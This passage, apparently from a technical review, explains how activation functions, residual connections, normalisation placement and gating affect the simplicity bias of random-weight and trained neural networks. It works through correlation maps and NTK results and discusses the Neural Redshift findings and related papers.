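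For the Gaussian bump, the weight magnitude probably explains the difference. If multiplying the weights by s narrows the bump to 1/s of its original width, the slope becomes s⁴/(1 + 2s²). This is 1/3 at s = 1 and passes 1 at s ≈ 1.55, where the network changes from ordered to chaotic. Teney and colleagues multiplied their standard weights by up to 30. Sine has no such threshold if every layer keeps a variance of 1, because its slope is then s² / tanh(s²), which is above 1 for every s.

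For GELU, part of the difference may come from how complexity is scored. In the spectral theory, a function becomes less complex as it flattens towards a constant, because most of its variance moves to degree 0. The LZ score in "Neural Redshift" does not reflect this flattening, because it rescales every function to its own range. The Fourier score, as defined in the paper's main text, leaves out the constant term.

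### Trained networks with other activation functions

These calculations concern random-weight networks. To find out whether the activation function also matters in training, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, compared ReLU with a triangular function called Hat. It rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1 to 2, and is 0 everywhere else. Three ReLU units can build one Hat unit:

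Hat(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

A ReLU network with enough units can therefore compute anything that a Hat network can. But changing the output weight of a Hat unit changes the function only in a small interval, while changing the output weight of a ReLU unit changes it everywhere on one side of the unit's bend.

Hong and colleagues analysed a network with one input and n evenly spaced hidden units, in which gradient descent trains only the output weights. With ReLU, the largest eigenvalue is about n⁴ times the smallest, which is on the order of 100 million times for 100 units. The components of the error with small eigenvalues oscillate rapidly and shrink slowest. With Hat units as narrow as the spacing between them, the ratio stays bounded however many units there are, so all components shrink at similar rates and the spectral bias should disappear.

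Experiments supported this. On the sum of ten sine waves used by Rahaman and colleagues, a six-layer ReLU network had a training loss of about 10^-3 after 80,000 passes through the data, while Hat networks learned all the frequencies quickly and reached about 10^-22 after 800 passes. In a test on two classes of MNIST digits with high-frequency noise in the labels, all frequency components had converged by step 200 with Hat, while the higher-frequency ones lagged far behind with ReLU.

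Several of these comparisons changed the scale of the weights or inputs as well as the activation function. In the test with ten waves, the standard deviation of the initial weights was about three to six times larger in the Hat networks than in the ReLU network. In other tests, Hat's input was multiplied by 100, which makes the triangle a hundred times narrower. These choices affect the results because Hat is not scale equivariant. They cannot explain the whole difference, because Hat also reproduced the fine detail of a photograph better than ReLU when both networks started from the same weight distribution.

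Losing the spectral bias would also make early stopping less effective against high-frequency noise. When Hong and colleagues added such noise to a smooth target, a ReLU network's error on the clean function fell early in training and then rose, much as in the MNIST test of Rahaman and colleagues. With the Hat activation, the error changed in nearly the same way during training at every noise frequency.

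Sahs and colleagues have since derived a formula that covers many activation functions at once. It applies to wide networks with one hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the output weights, starting from zero. Among all the functions that fit the examples, training then picks the one with the smallest total penalty, where a wave of frequency k contributes its squared size multiplied by

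k^(D−1) / |φ̂(k)|².

Here D is the number of inputs, and φ̂(k) is the strength of frequency k in the activation function. The formula assumes that the points where the units' inputs cross zero are evenly spread, which is only approximately true in practice.

The factor that depends on the activation function, 1/|φ̂(k)|², is k⁴ for ReLU and k² × e^(σ²k²) for erf. A smaller σ makes erf rise more steeply from low to high, as larger input weights would. The table uses these factors, and the one for a triangle activation, to compare waves of frequency 3 and frequency 1 in a network with one input.

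| Activation | Penalty at frequency 3 relative to frequency 1 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 81 |
| Erf with a gentle rise (σ = 1) | about 27,000 |
| Erf with a steep rise (σ = 0.1) | about 10 |
| Triangle 0.2 wide | about 1.01 |

An S-shaped activation function can therefore give a much stronger bias towards low frequencies than ReLU, or a weaker one, depending on how steep it is. Hong and colleagues found a clear spectral bias in shallow tanh networks with small initial weights, and they also observed one with sine. With ReLU, scaling the input multiplies the penalty by the same factor at every frequency, so the ratio stays at 81.

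The formula also implies a limit on the 2022 result. Hat removes the bias only up to a certain frequency, because the triangle's penalty is nearly flat only for waves that are long compared with its width.

The remaining factor, k^(D−1), is the same for every activation function. With ten inputs, this factor alone makes the penalty on a wave of frequency 3 nearly 20,000 times as large as the penalty on a wave of frequency 1. Even a shallow network with a steep activation function therefore has some bias towards low frequencies when it has many inputs. But a suitable activation function can outweigh this factor. One example, listed by Sahs and colleagues, is a "wavepacket", a short burst of oscillation whose penalty is lowest near its own frequency.

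To check that training follows this rule, they compared networks of 20,000 units, trained on 20 random points, with the solution found by a separate optimisation program. The average difference was 5.5% of the function's highest value for ReLU and 2.0% for erf. Networks usually train their input weights too, and no equally simple formula exists for those. The derivation also doesn't cover deep networks, where an S-shaped function such as tanh can lose the bias through the build-up described by the correlation map. Mingard, Rees and colleagues later used this sensitivity of tanh to deliberately change the strength of the prior.

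### Whether near-constant functions are useful

Much of the low complexity of deep ReLU networks in the spectral theory comes from flattening, but flatness alone doesn't make an activation function useful, because a constant function cannot distinguish inputs. The Gaussian bump at its standard width flattens networks far more than ReLU does. In the simulations of Di Lillo and colleagues, the highest and lowest values of a 20-layer network differed by about 0.00003 with the Gaussian bump and about 1.3 with ReLU. Because the bump's slope is 1/3, each layer removes about two thirds of the variance that distinguishes one input from another.

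Such a network would be very hard to train. After 20 layers, less than a billionth of the variance lies outside the constant component, and the eigenvalues of the other components are correspondingly small. Gradient descent on the last layer would therefore learn every useful pattern more than a billion times more slowly than the constant. In a ReLU network of the same depth, about 5% of the variance remains for telling unrelated inputs apart.

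The shape of what remains after subtracting a function's constant part can help a network generalise. A large constant plus a little white noise would count as nearly constant, but its value at one point would be no help in predicting how it varies nearby. In a ReLU network, the remainder mostly varies slowly. Teney and colleagues' LZ scores are evidence for this, because they stay low for ReLU even though the measure first stretches every function to its full range.

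## Residual connections

A residual connection, also known as a skip connection or shortcut, adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If the block computes F(x), the next block receives

x + F(x)

instead of F(x) alone. F is the branch, and the running sum that passes from block to block is the stream. Kaiming He and colleagues published the design in 2016 for image recognition, and it made networks with hundreds of layers practical to train.

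Two blocks in a row compute x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)). If the branches were linear, this would split into four terms: x, F₁(x), F₂(x) and F₂(F₁(x)). Each term is a path through the network that either enters or skips each branch, so L blocks contain 2^L paths. With 20 blocks there are about a million paths. Only one goes through all 20 branches, and 74% go through between 8 and 12. Real branches are nonlinear, so the sum does not split exactly, but the linear case suggests that a deep residual network may behave like a mixture of shallower ones.

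### The shortcut in "Neural Redshift"

Teney and colleagues put a shortcut around each activation function φ, so that a hidden layer computes y = Wx + b and passes on y + φ(y). In their random-weight networks, this reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation function, whatever the depth. Complexity still depended on weight magnitude, though less than without shortcuts. They attribute the growth of complexity with depth to the accumulation of nonlinearities, which the shortcuts bypass.

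The residual connections in the "Neural Redshift" networks are unusual because they skip only the activation function φ, so every path still goes through every weight matrix. The result is the same as a plain network that uses y + φ(y) as its activation function instead of φ(y). In a standard residual network, the shortcut skips a whole block of two or three layers, including their weights, and in a transformer it skips an attention or feed-forward block.

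With ReLU, the new activation function has a slope of 2 for positive inputs and 1 for negative ones, so it bends less sharply than ReLU. Tanh, sine and the Gaussian bump never exceed 1 in size, so when y is large, y plus the activation is nearly y, and the layer is nearly linear. If y has a standard deviation of 10 and two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, a plain tanh layer lowers the correlation to about 0.7, while one with this shortcut leaves it at almost exactly 0.9. Large weights make a plain tanh network complex, but with the shortcut they also make the linear part dominate. This probably accounts for much of the drop in complexity, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a standard block.

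### The correlation map with a shortcut

The correlation map gives an estimate for the standard placement. Assume that the network is very wide, that it has no bias terms, and that each branch ends in its own fresh random weights. The branch output is then uncorrelated with the stream, so the similarities of the two parts simply add. If the stream and the branch also have equal variance, the new correlation is the average

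c' = [c + κ(c)] / 2,

where κ is the correlation map of the plain layer. Repeating this for the two activation functions of the previous section gives the following values.

| Network | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated tanh, plain | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Saturated tanh, with shortcuts | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| ReLU, plain | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
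| ReLU, with shortcuts | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Ten layers with shortcuts behave roughly like five plain layers, which would give 0.14 for saturated tanh and 0.74 for ReLU. This fits the view of a residual network as a collection of paths, since the average path through ten blocks passes through five residual branches.

Under these assumptions, shortcuts make a deep network act like a shallower one. This lowers complexity in tanh networks, as Teney and colleagues found, and slows the flattening of ReLU networks towards a constant function. Shortcuts therefore make a deep ReLU network slightly less simple by measures that treat flatness as simplicity. The LZ score in "Neural Redshift" is not one of these measures.

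The shortcut also cannot move a network from one regime to the other. If the plain map has slope s at c = 1, the new map has slope (1 + s)/2, which is above 1 exactly when s is. A tanh network with a slope of 1.18 would have a slope of 1.09 with shortcuts. A small difference between two inputs grows about 27-fold over 20 plain layers, and it takes about 40 layers to grow as much with shortcuts.

### When the stream keeps growing

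The assumption that the branch and the stream have equal variance suits ReLU, because the output of a ReLU branch grows in proportion to the stream. With suitable weights, the two variances stay equal at every depth. A tanh branch has a bounded output, so its variance can continue to match the stream's only if the stream is rescaled after each addition.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out what happens without rescaling. Each tanh branch adds roughly the same amount of variance, so after l blocks the stream has about l times as much variance as one branch, and the next branch contributes a share of only about 1/l. The correlation therefore changes more and more slowly. If the branch output has no bias terms, the correlation of two different inputs still tends to 0, but only in proportion to

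l^(−0.36),

where the exponent is 2/π − 1. Once the correlation is small, a plain saturated network needs about 5 more layers to reduce it tenfold, and the equal-variance network needs about 11 or 12. With a growing stream, the depth must increase more than 500-fold.

Bias terms at the end of the branch change the limit. In one example, Yang and Schoenholz gave the last weights of the branch a variance of 1.5 and the last biases a variance of 0.5. By their formula, the correlation between any two different inputs then tends to exactly 0.5, so the network neither merges the inputs nor makes them unrelated. The correlation approaches this limit slowly too. They describe such networks as hovering near the edge of chaos for many layers.

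In ReLU residual networks, the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks as the inverse square of the depth, the same power as in a plain network, but the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially. In simulations of these networks without normalisation, values exceeded the floating-point range after about 100 layers.

Yang and Schoenholz also trained many of these networks on MNIST. With tanh, the largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to depth, as they had predicted from the growth of the gradients. With ReLU, the best networks were those that pushed two inputs furthest apart without causing numerical overflow. The correlation did not predict accuracy in any of their experiments. The correlation map is therefore useful for understanding what random-weight networks compute, but a poor guide to which will train well.

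### Smoother functions after training

To study training, several groups have worked out the NTK of residual networks with the block

x + α × Vφ(Wx),

where V and W are tables of weights and α sets the strength of the branch. Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, proved that this kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width. They then compared it with the kernel of a plain ReLU network by fitting a few points on a circle. They scaled each fitted function to the same overall size and used the size of its second derivative as a measure of roughness.

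The residual kernel gave much smoother functions than the plain one with α = 0.1, but only slightly smoother ones with α = 1. Going from 5 to 15 hidden layers made the plain network's functions clearly rougher, but had a moderate effect on the residual network with α = 1 and almost none with α = 0.1. Networks with 500 units per layer, trained with SGD or Adam, showed a similar pattern, although the theory does not cover them.

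Tirer and colleagues also derived upper limits on how steep the trained functions can be. For L layers with standard weights, the limit is proportional to (1 + 9α)^L for the residual network and 3^(L−1) for the plain one. With five layers and α = 0.1, these are about 25 and 81, so the residual network has the lower limit. With α = 1 they are 100,000 and 81, yet the residual functions were still slightly smoother in the experiments. The limits are therefore too loose to rank the two designs alone. Tirer and colleagues add that the residual network's advantage may disappear with the smooth erf activation.

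### Equal decay rates and different kernels

A later analysis seems to contradict this. Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, studied ReLU networks whose inputs have d coordinates and lie on a sphere. They proved that the eigenvalues of the residual NTK shrink as

k^(−d)

at high frequencies k, exactly as they do without shortcuts. With three coordinates, for example, doubling the frequency divides the eigenvalue by eight in both cases. The journal version, Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2024), again reports polynomial decay.

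Both kernels therefore have the same function space. A kernel assigns each function a penalty equal to the sum, over the function's components, of squared size divided by eigenvalue. The function space contains every function whose penalty is finite, which for a given function depends only on how fast the eigenvalues shrink as k goes to infinity. In this sense, shortcuts don't make the learned functions smoother.

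But kernel regression returns the function with the smallest penalty among those that fit the data, and that function depends on the eigenvalues themselves, not just on how fast they decay. Suppose two kernels both have an eigenvalue of 1 at frequency 1, while at higher frequencies one has eigenvalues of k^(−3) and the other 0.02 × k^(−3). The decay rates are the same, but the second kernel penalises every high frequency 50 times as heavily, so its fit to the same points will contain much less high-frequency variation.

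Belfer and colleagues' formulas show that shortcuts can make a difference of about this size. They compare each NTK with the Laplace kernel e^(−c × distance), which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. The constant c measures the steepness of the peak, and it also determines the factor in front of k^(−d). For L hidden layers it is

- L / 2π for a plain network,
- (1 + α²L) / (2π(1 + α²)) for a residual network.

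With 100 layers, the steepness is 15.9 for the plain network and 8.0 for a residual network with α = 1, which again matches a plain network half as deep. If α is 1/√L, the steepness falls to 0.32, about a fiftieth of the plain network's.

Belfer and colleagues use this to reply to Tirer and colleagues. They point out that the residual network's functions in the 2020 experiments are only piecewise smooth, even with small α, as one would expect if the function space has not changed. So the shortcut keeps the kinks but can make them smaller.

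A very steep kernel generalises badly because each training example affects the prediction only nearby. The NTK of a deep plain ReLU network has this problem, even though the network itself computes a nearly constant function when its weights are random. Belfer and colleagues tested the consequences using kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives test accuracy.

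| Kernel | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | CIFAR-10, 100 layers | SVHN, 5 layers | SVHN, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.3% | 48.3% | 74.4% | 21.1% |
| Residual, α = 1/√L | 58.3% | 58.3% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| Residual, α = 1/L | 58.2% | 57.5% | 73.6% | 74.9% |

With α = 1, the residual kernel also gets less accurate with depth. Its average accuracy on 63 small datasets fell from 86.0% with 5 layers to 79.9% with 100. To keep a very deep kernel stable, the network needs both the shortcut and a branch that gets weaker as depth increases.

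On CIFAR-10, the best plain kernel was as accurate as the best residual one, whereas real residual networks clearly outperform plain networks. Belfer and colleagues conclude that the NTK explains only part of residual networks' success. The rest may come from easier optimisation, finite width or convolution.

### Convolutional networks

Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to convolutional ReLU networks in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*. The eigenvalues also shrink at similar rates with and without shortcuts in these networks. In an example with four input pixels, they computed the eigenvalues of the random-weight kernel numerically. For a wave confined to one pixel, the eigenvalues shrank roughly as k^(−5.25) without shortcuts and k^(−5.3) with them. For a wave spread over all four pixels, the exponents were −9.8 without shortcuts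 and −9.85 with them.

The kernels of residual and plain networks differ in the constant factors on their eigenvalues. In a lower bound on the eigenvalues, the constant for the residual kernel is a weighted sum of the constants for plain networks of every depth from 1 to L. This fits the view of a residual network as a collection of paths of different lengths. Barzilai and colleagues take it as theoretical support for Veit and colleagues' 2016 observation that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones.

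In a convolutional network, this mixture also makes residual kernels give more weight to nearby pixels than plain kernels do. A shallow network uses only a small patch of the image, because each layer combines only neighbouring pixels. Barzilai and colleagues found the same tendency to favour nearby pixels in networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is a preference for local patterns rather than low frequencies, so a single score such as Fourier complexity would not capture it.

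Shortcuts also make the random-weight kernel easier to train with. The relevant quantity is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, computed on the training examples. Gradient descent takes longer when it is high. If all n examples have the same correlation b with one another, the condition number is

1 + nb / (1 − b).

For 100 unrelated inputs and ten fully connected ReLU layers, the correlations in the earlier table give a condition number of about 680 without shortcuts and 240 with them. Barzilai and colleagues proved that shortcuts also lower the approximate condition number in sufficiently deep convolutional networks. Shortcuts slow the flattening, which leaves more variation for gradient descent to use.

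### How strong the branch should be

The kernel papers disagree about the best α for very deep networks. Tian and Yu (2024) show in *Improve Generalization Ability of Deep Wide Residual Network* that with a constant α, the functions associated with the residual NTK become impossible to learn as depth tends to infinity. Decreasing α slowly with depth may not prevent this, so they recommend decreasing it rapidly.

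Barzilai and colleagues prefer α = 1 for convolutional networks. They proved that if α shrinks faster than 1/√L, the kernel approaches that of a one-layer linear network, which cannot learn nonlinear functions. Belfer and colleagues had found a more useful limit for fully connected networks, the NTK of a network with one hidden layer, but they assumed that the last layer stays fixed during training. According to Barzilai and colleagues, training that layer makes the limit linear for fully connected networks too.

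Both extremes fit the view that a shortcut reduces effective depth. A constant α reduces it by a fixed proportion, so an infinitely deep network still has infinite effective depth and the problems that come with it. If α falls too fast, the branches contribute almost nothing. But these are limits of infinite depth, and a network with a few dozen blocks can be far from either. The original residual networks used α = 1, but they also normalised the values inside each branch, a step these kernel calculations leave out.

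## Layer normalisation

The original residual networks kept their internal values at a steady size with batch normalisation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly use layer normalisation or a close relative. If the d units of a layer have the values h₁, …, h_d, layer normalisation replaces each one with

gᵢ × (hᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ,

where μ is the mean of the d values and σ is their standard deviation. Training adjusts the gain gᵢ and the offset bᵢ, which start at 1 and 0.

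Suppose three units have the values 1, 3 and 5. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 1.63, so layer normalisation changes them to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Weights and biases ten times as large would give 10, 30 and 50, but the normalised values would be the same because the mean and standard deviation would also be ten times as large. Without normalisation, tanh would turn 10, 30 and 50 into three values that are almost exactly 1. After normalisation it returns −0.84, 0 and 0.84 in both cases, so enlarging the weights no longer saturates the units.

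### Weight magnitude and the level of complexity

Teney and colleagues placed layer normalisation directly before each activation function, so that a hidden layer computes φ(LN(Wx + b)). In their random-weight networks, this removed the effect of weight magnitude on complexity for all the activation functions.

As with plain ReLU networks, the invariance is not quite exact, because the biases stayed fixed while the weights grew. With weights α times as large,

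LN(αWx + b) = LN(Wx + b/α),

so the function approaches a fixed limit as α grows. In that limit the first layer discards the length of the input and keeps only its direction. The inputs (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8) then produce the same output.

"Neural Redshift" claims both that layer normalisation stops complexity from depending on the scale of the weights and that it lowers complexity. The paper's plot of complexity against weight magnitude supports the first claim, and its caption describes the sensitivity as "essentially absent" with layer normalisation. But complexity could be insensitive to weight magnitude and still be high. The second claim appears in the summary table, which lists layer normalisation among the components that lower complexity. This is fair in comparison with an unnormalised tanh network that has large weights. However, Teney and colleagues rescale every score to the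 range they observed, so "low" is always relative to the other networks they tested.

The correlation map roughly indicates the level at which complexity settles. In a very wide network, normalising before the activation fixes the variance of each layer's values at the square of the gain. The table shows the map's slope at c = 1, without biases or offsets. The network is chaotic if this slope is above 1.

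| Activation | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1 | Gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| Sine | 1.02 | 1.31 | 4.00 |
| Gaussian bump | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.78 |

At the default gain of 1, a normalised tanh network is still chaotic, but much less so than a saturated one. Over the six layers that Teney and colleagues tested, a slope of 1.18 raises the typical frequency by a factor of only about 1.6. The growth is large in deeper networks, such as those in the tanh simulations of Di Lillo and colleagues. Those simulations kept the variance at 1 in every layer, as layer normalisation would. Layer normalisation therefore makes complexity independent of weight magnitude, but the activation function, the gain and the depth determine whether that complexity is low.

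### The gain as a dial

Teney and colleagues suggest that the learned gain can control the complexity of the functions a network tends to learn. Without normalisation, if the activation function is sensitive to weight magnitude, shifting this tendency requires changing a whole weight matrix. With normalisation before the activation, changing the gain, a single number, is enough. Their example is GELU, which is only slightly sensitive to weight magnitude, so the gain would have a small effect there.

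The table of slopes shows how much the range varies. Doubling the gain from 1 to 2 moves a network with Gaussian activations from the ordered regime to the chaotic one, but in a ReLU network it only multiplies the output. Standard layer normalisation also has a separate gain for every unit, and these act like a single gain only if they rise or fall together. Teney and colleagues scaled them all together in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, and the complexity of its output changed, but this does not establish that training adjusts complexity in this way.

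### Normalisation after the activation

A theorem from the previous year seems to show the opposite. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, proved that layer normalisation combined with a nonlinear activation function drives the representations of different inputs apart as depth increases. At the end point, which they call isometry, all the representations have equal length and are at right angles to one another. For two representations of equal length with correlation c, the paper's measure of isometry is √(1 − c²), which is 0.44 at c = 0.9 and 1 at c = 0.

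Part of their argument holds for any weights, trained or random. Dividing each representation by its length never lowers the isometry, and raises it if the lengths differ. They also observed this increase in trained networks, including GPT-2. But the division leaves the angles between representations unchanged, so it cannot make similar inputs less similar.

The angles change in the second part, which applies to very wide networks with random Gaussian weights. Each layer shrinks the ratio |c|/(1 − |c|), where c is the correlation, by at least a factor β. This factor lies between 1 and 2. It is 1 for a linear activation and about 1.27 for ReLU. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.9 has a ratio of 9, which ten layers reduce to at most 0.85, so the correlation ends up below 0.46.

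Joudaki and colleagues place the normalisation after the activation, whereas Teney and colleagues place it before. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, had already proved that, for infinitely wide networks and inputs of equal length, layer normalisation has no effect before the activation, but after it is equivalent to shifting and rescaling the activation function to have mean 0 and variance 1. They also proved that any nonlinear activation function treated in this way puts the network in the chaotic regime if the biases are small enough.

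For ReLU, one can work out the consequences from the correlation map κ of the plain layer. Subtracting the average removes the correlation of 1/π that a ReLU layer gives to unrelated inputs, and the new map is

c' = [κ(c) − 1/π] / [1 − 1/π].

| Normalisation | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| After ReLU | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
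| Before ReLU | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Layer normalisation after ReLU separates the inputs because it subtracts the mean. If it only divided by the size of the values, the correlations would be the same as with normalisation before ReLU, because in a wide network all the representations already have the same length. Joudaki and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting a fixed constant from the activation function (about 0.40 for ReLU) instead of each layer's measured mean, which also produced isometry.

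The activation function also matters, because centring has an effect only if the average output is not zero. It therefore changes nothing for tanh and sine, whose average output is zero. For these functions, where normalisation is placed determines whether the size of the weights still matters. Normalising after the activation does not prevent saturation, because the next layer's weights are then applied and the result goes straight into the next activation. By Joudaki and colleagues' formula, doubling the weights raises β for sine from 1.15 to 1.85 but leaves β for ReLU unchanged.

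The two results are therefore compatible. Normalisation before the activation protects tanh and sine networks from large weights and changes little for ReLU networks. Normalisation after the activation makes ReLU networks chaotic, with a slope of π/(π − 1), or about 1.47. The typical frequency should then rise about threefold over six layers and 46-fold over 20. These increases are predictions, because Joudaki and colleagues measured the similarity of representations rather than Fourier or LZ complexity. If they are right, layer normalisation after the activation raises the complexity of deep ReLU networks, the opposite of the entry in the "Neural Redshift" table.

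Moving a network moderately towards chaos may still be useful. Jacot and colleagues showed that the NTK of a very deep chaotic network treats all inputs as unrelated, which makes training fast but limits generalisation. In a strongly ordered network, the NTK becomes nearly constant and training slows down. They found a sizeable constant component even in a six-layer ReLU network close to the edge of chaos, and suggest moving slightly towards chaos to reduce it.

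### Normalisation as a source of nonlinearity

Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the input. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that a network containing only linear layers and layer normalisation can assign any labels to m examples with just three units per layer, if the number of layers can grow in proportion to m.

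Their construction for XOR shows how dividing by length lets a network compute a function that no linear network can. From two bits a and b, a linear layer computes the pair (0.71 × (a − b), 0.5). The next step divides the pair by its length. If the bits are equal, the pair is (0, 0.5) and its second number becomes 1. If they differ, the length is 0.87 and the second number becomes 0.58. A threshold between 0.58 and 1 then gives the answer.

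Ni and colleagues also trained these networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. A linear classifier fitted about 18.5% of the labels, and the network with layer normalisation reached 55.9%. When they split each layer of 256 units into 32 groups and normalised each group separately, an eight-layer network fitted every label.

This result concerns what a network can compute with well-chosen weights, so it is compatible with the results of Teney and colleagues. When the weights are random, a wide layer has a mean close to zero and a standard deviation nearly proportional to the length of the input. For inputs of equal length, the divisor is therefore almost constant and the layer is almost linear. This is consistent with Joudaki and colleagues' theory, in which β is exactly 1 without an activation function. Small groups of units make the divisor vary more, which probably explains why grouping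 helped so much. Layer normalisation can thus add capacity without making the typical random-weight network much more complex.

### Batch normalisation and RMSNorm

Batch normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation of each unit across a batch of examples, while layer normalisation computes them for each example across the units. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation weakens the preference of ReLU networks for near-constant functions, but their theorems covered only networks without it.

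Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues have since supplied the missing theory in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025). They measured the fraction of a dataset that an untrained network puts into one of two classes, which is close to the count of ones that Mingard and colleagues used. They proved the following for ReLU networks.

| Placement | Layer normalisation | Batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
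| Before ReLU | One class dominates more as depth grows | A moderate imbalance that depth does not increase |
| After ReLU | Close to an even split | Close to an even split |

The suspicion from 2019 was therefore correct, although the strength of the effect depends on where the normalisation is placed. The theorems assume random Gaussian inputs, but simulations with CIFAR-10 images closely matched their predictions. Results on MNIST, where many pixels hardly vary between images, deviated more from the predictions, but normalisation before the activation again gave the greater imbalance.

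A small example shows why layer and batch normalisation have different effects when applied before the activation. Suppose three units have the values (5, −4, −1) for one input and (4, −5, 1) for another. Each set already has a mean of zero, so layer normalisation only rescales it and the two inputs remain similar. Batch normalisation removes what the inputs have in common by subtracting each unit's average over the two, (4.5, −4.5, 0), which leaves (0.5, 0.5, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1). Each ReLU layer makes the inputs somewhat similar again, but the next batch normalisation removes that similarity before it builds up.

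Like entropy, an even split between the classes is a poor measure of a function's complexity, but it may help training. Francazi and colleagues trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with batch normalisation before the activation, as is usual, and once with it after. The second version learned faster and treated the classes more evenly early in training.

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides values by their root mean square without subtracting their mean. Francazi and colleagues point out that the mean across a wide layer is zero before training, so RMSNorm and layer normalisation start out equivalent, and they extend their layer normalisation results to RMSNorm. That reasoning applies when the normalisation comes before the activation. After ReLU, the mean is clearly positive and RMSNorm would not remove it, so the network should keep both its imbalance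 and its tendency to represent different inputs similarly.

### Before or after the shortcut

In a network with residual connections, designers also choose where to put normalisation relative to the shortcut. The original transformer normalised the sum, LN(x + F(x)), which is called post-norm. Many newer models use pre-norm, which normalises only the input to the branch, x + F(LN(x)). Francazi and colleagues use the same two names for a separate choice, whether normalisation comes before or after the activation.

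The shortcut's placement changes how much each block contributes. This example assumes the stream starts with a variance of 1 and every branch adds an uncorrelated output with a variance of 1. With post-norm, each normalisation halves the variance of the sum, so the share from everything earlier halves at every block. With pre-norm, nothing shrinks the stream, so its variance grows and each new block contributes a smaller share of the total. The table compares the two after ten blocks, using the correlation map for ReLU branches.

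| After 10 blocks | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance from the last block | 9% | 50% |
| Share from the original input | 9% | 0.1% |
| Average number of branches on a path | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation of two unrelated inputs | 0.44 | 0.71 |

In a network with 100 blocks, the average path would pass through about four branches with pre-norm and 50 with post-norm. A deep pre-norm network with random weights therefore behaves like a very shallow one. This limits how much complexity grows in networks where depth would increase it, and slows the flattening of ReLU networks. Earlier work that Francazi and colleagues summarise found that pre-norm also makes deep transformers more stable to train, whereas post-norm often needs a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start.

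The blocks contribute equally only before training. In a transformer's feed-forward block, one weight matrix lies between the normalisation and the activation, and another lies between the activation and the residual stream. Larger weights in the first matrix can still change how nonlinearly the activation transforms its input, and larger weights in the second can give a late block more influence than its initial share.

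## Random transformers: attention, gating and depth combined

A transformer combines components covered so far that lower complexity with others that raise it. It represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). In each block, an attention layer updates every vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Shortcuts carry the vectors around both parts, and layer normalisation rescales the vectors.

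### Multiplicative interactions

An ordinary layer adds up its inputs with fixed weights, while a multiplicative interaction multiplies one internal signal by another. Teney and colleagues tested this in the form of a gate. Each hidden layer of their multilayer perceptrons computed

φ(Wx + b) × logistic(W′x + b′),

where the logistic function rises from 0 to 1 and W′ and b′ are a second set of weights and biases. In random-weight networks, gates clearly raised complexity. The effect depended on depth and weight magnitude, and it appeared even with ReLU.

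Multiplying two signals can create frequencies that neither contains. The product of two waves with frequencies 3 and 5, for example, is a mixture of waves with frequencies 2 and 8. ReLU does not prevent this rise in frequency. In a very wide network without bias terms, the correlation map of a gated layer is the product of the maps of its two factors, so their slopes at c = 1 add up. ReLU already has a slope of exactly 1, so any gate that varies with the input pushes the total above 1 and makes the network chaotic. If the gate's inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the total slope is about 1.15, which raises the typical frequency about 1.5-fold over six layers. With a standard deviation of 10, the total slope is about 2.4 and the typical frequency rises about 14-fold.

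Attention is also multiplicative. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax), and multiplies the tokens' vectors by these weights. Teney and colleagues therefore list attention among the parts of a transformer that raise complexity, but they measured only gates in isolation. In an untrained transformer with small parameters, the scores are similar, so attention roughly averages the tokens. Averaging makes the output depend less on each token, which should lower complexity.

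### The untrained GPT-2 experiment

To test a whole transformer, Teney and colleagues generated text with an untrained GPT-2. For each sequence, they drew new random weights from the model's default distribution and supplied one random token. The model then generated 100 tokens greedily, choosing the most probable token at each step. They averaged the LZ complexity over 1,000 sequences.

The standard model, with GELU activations and 12 blocks, produced relatively simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine made them more complex. Raising the normalisation gain generally increased complexity, as larger weights did in multilayer perceptrons. With Gaussian activations, complexity started low but rose above that of most other activations as the gain increased. Adding blocks magnified the differences between activations and between gains.

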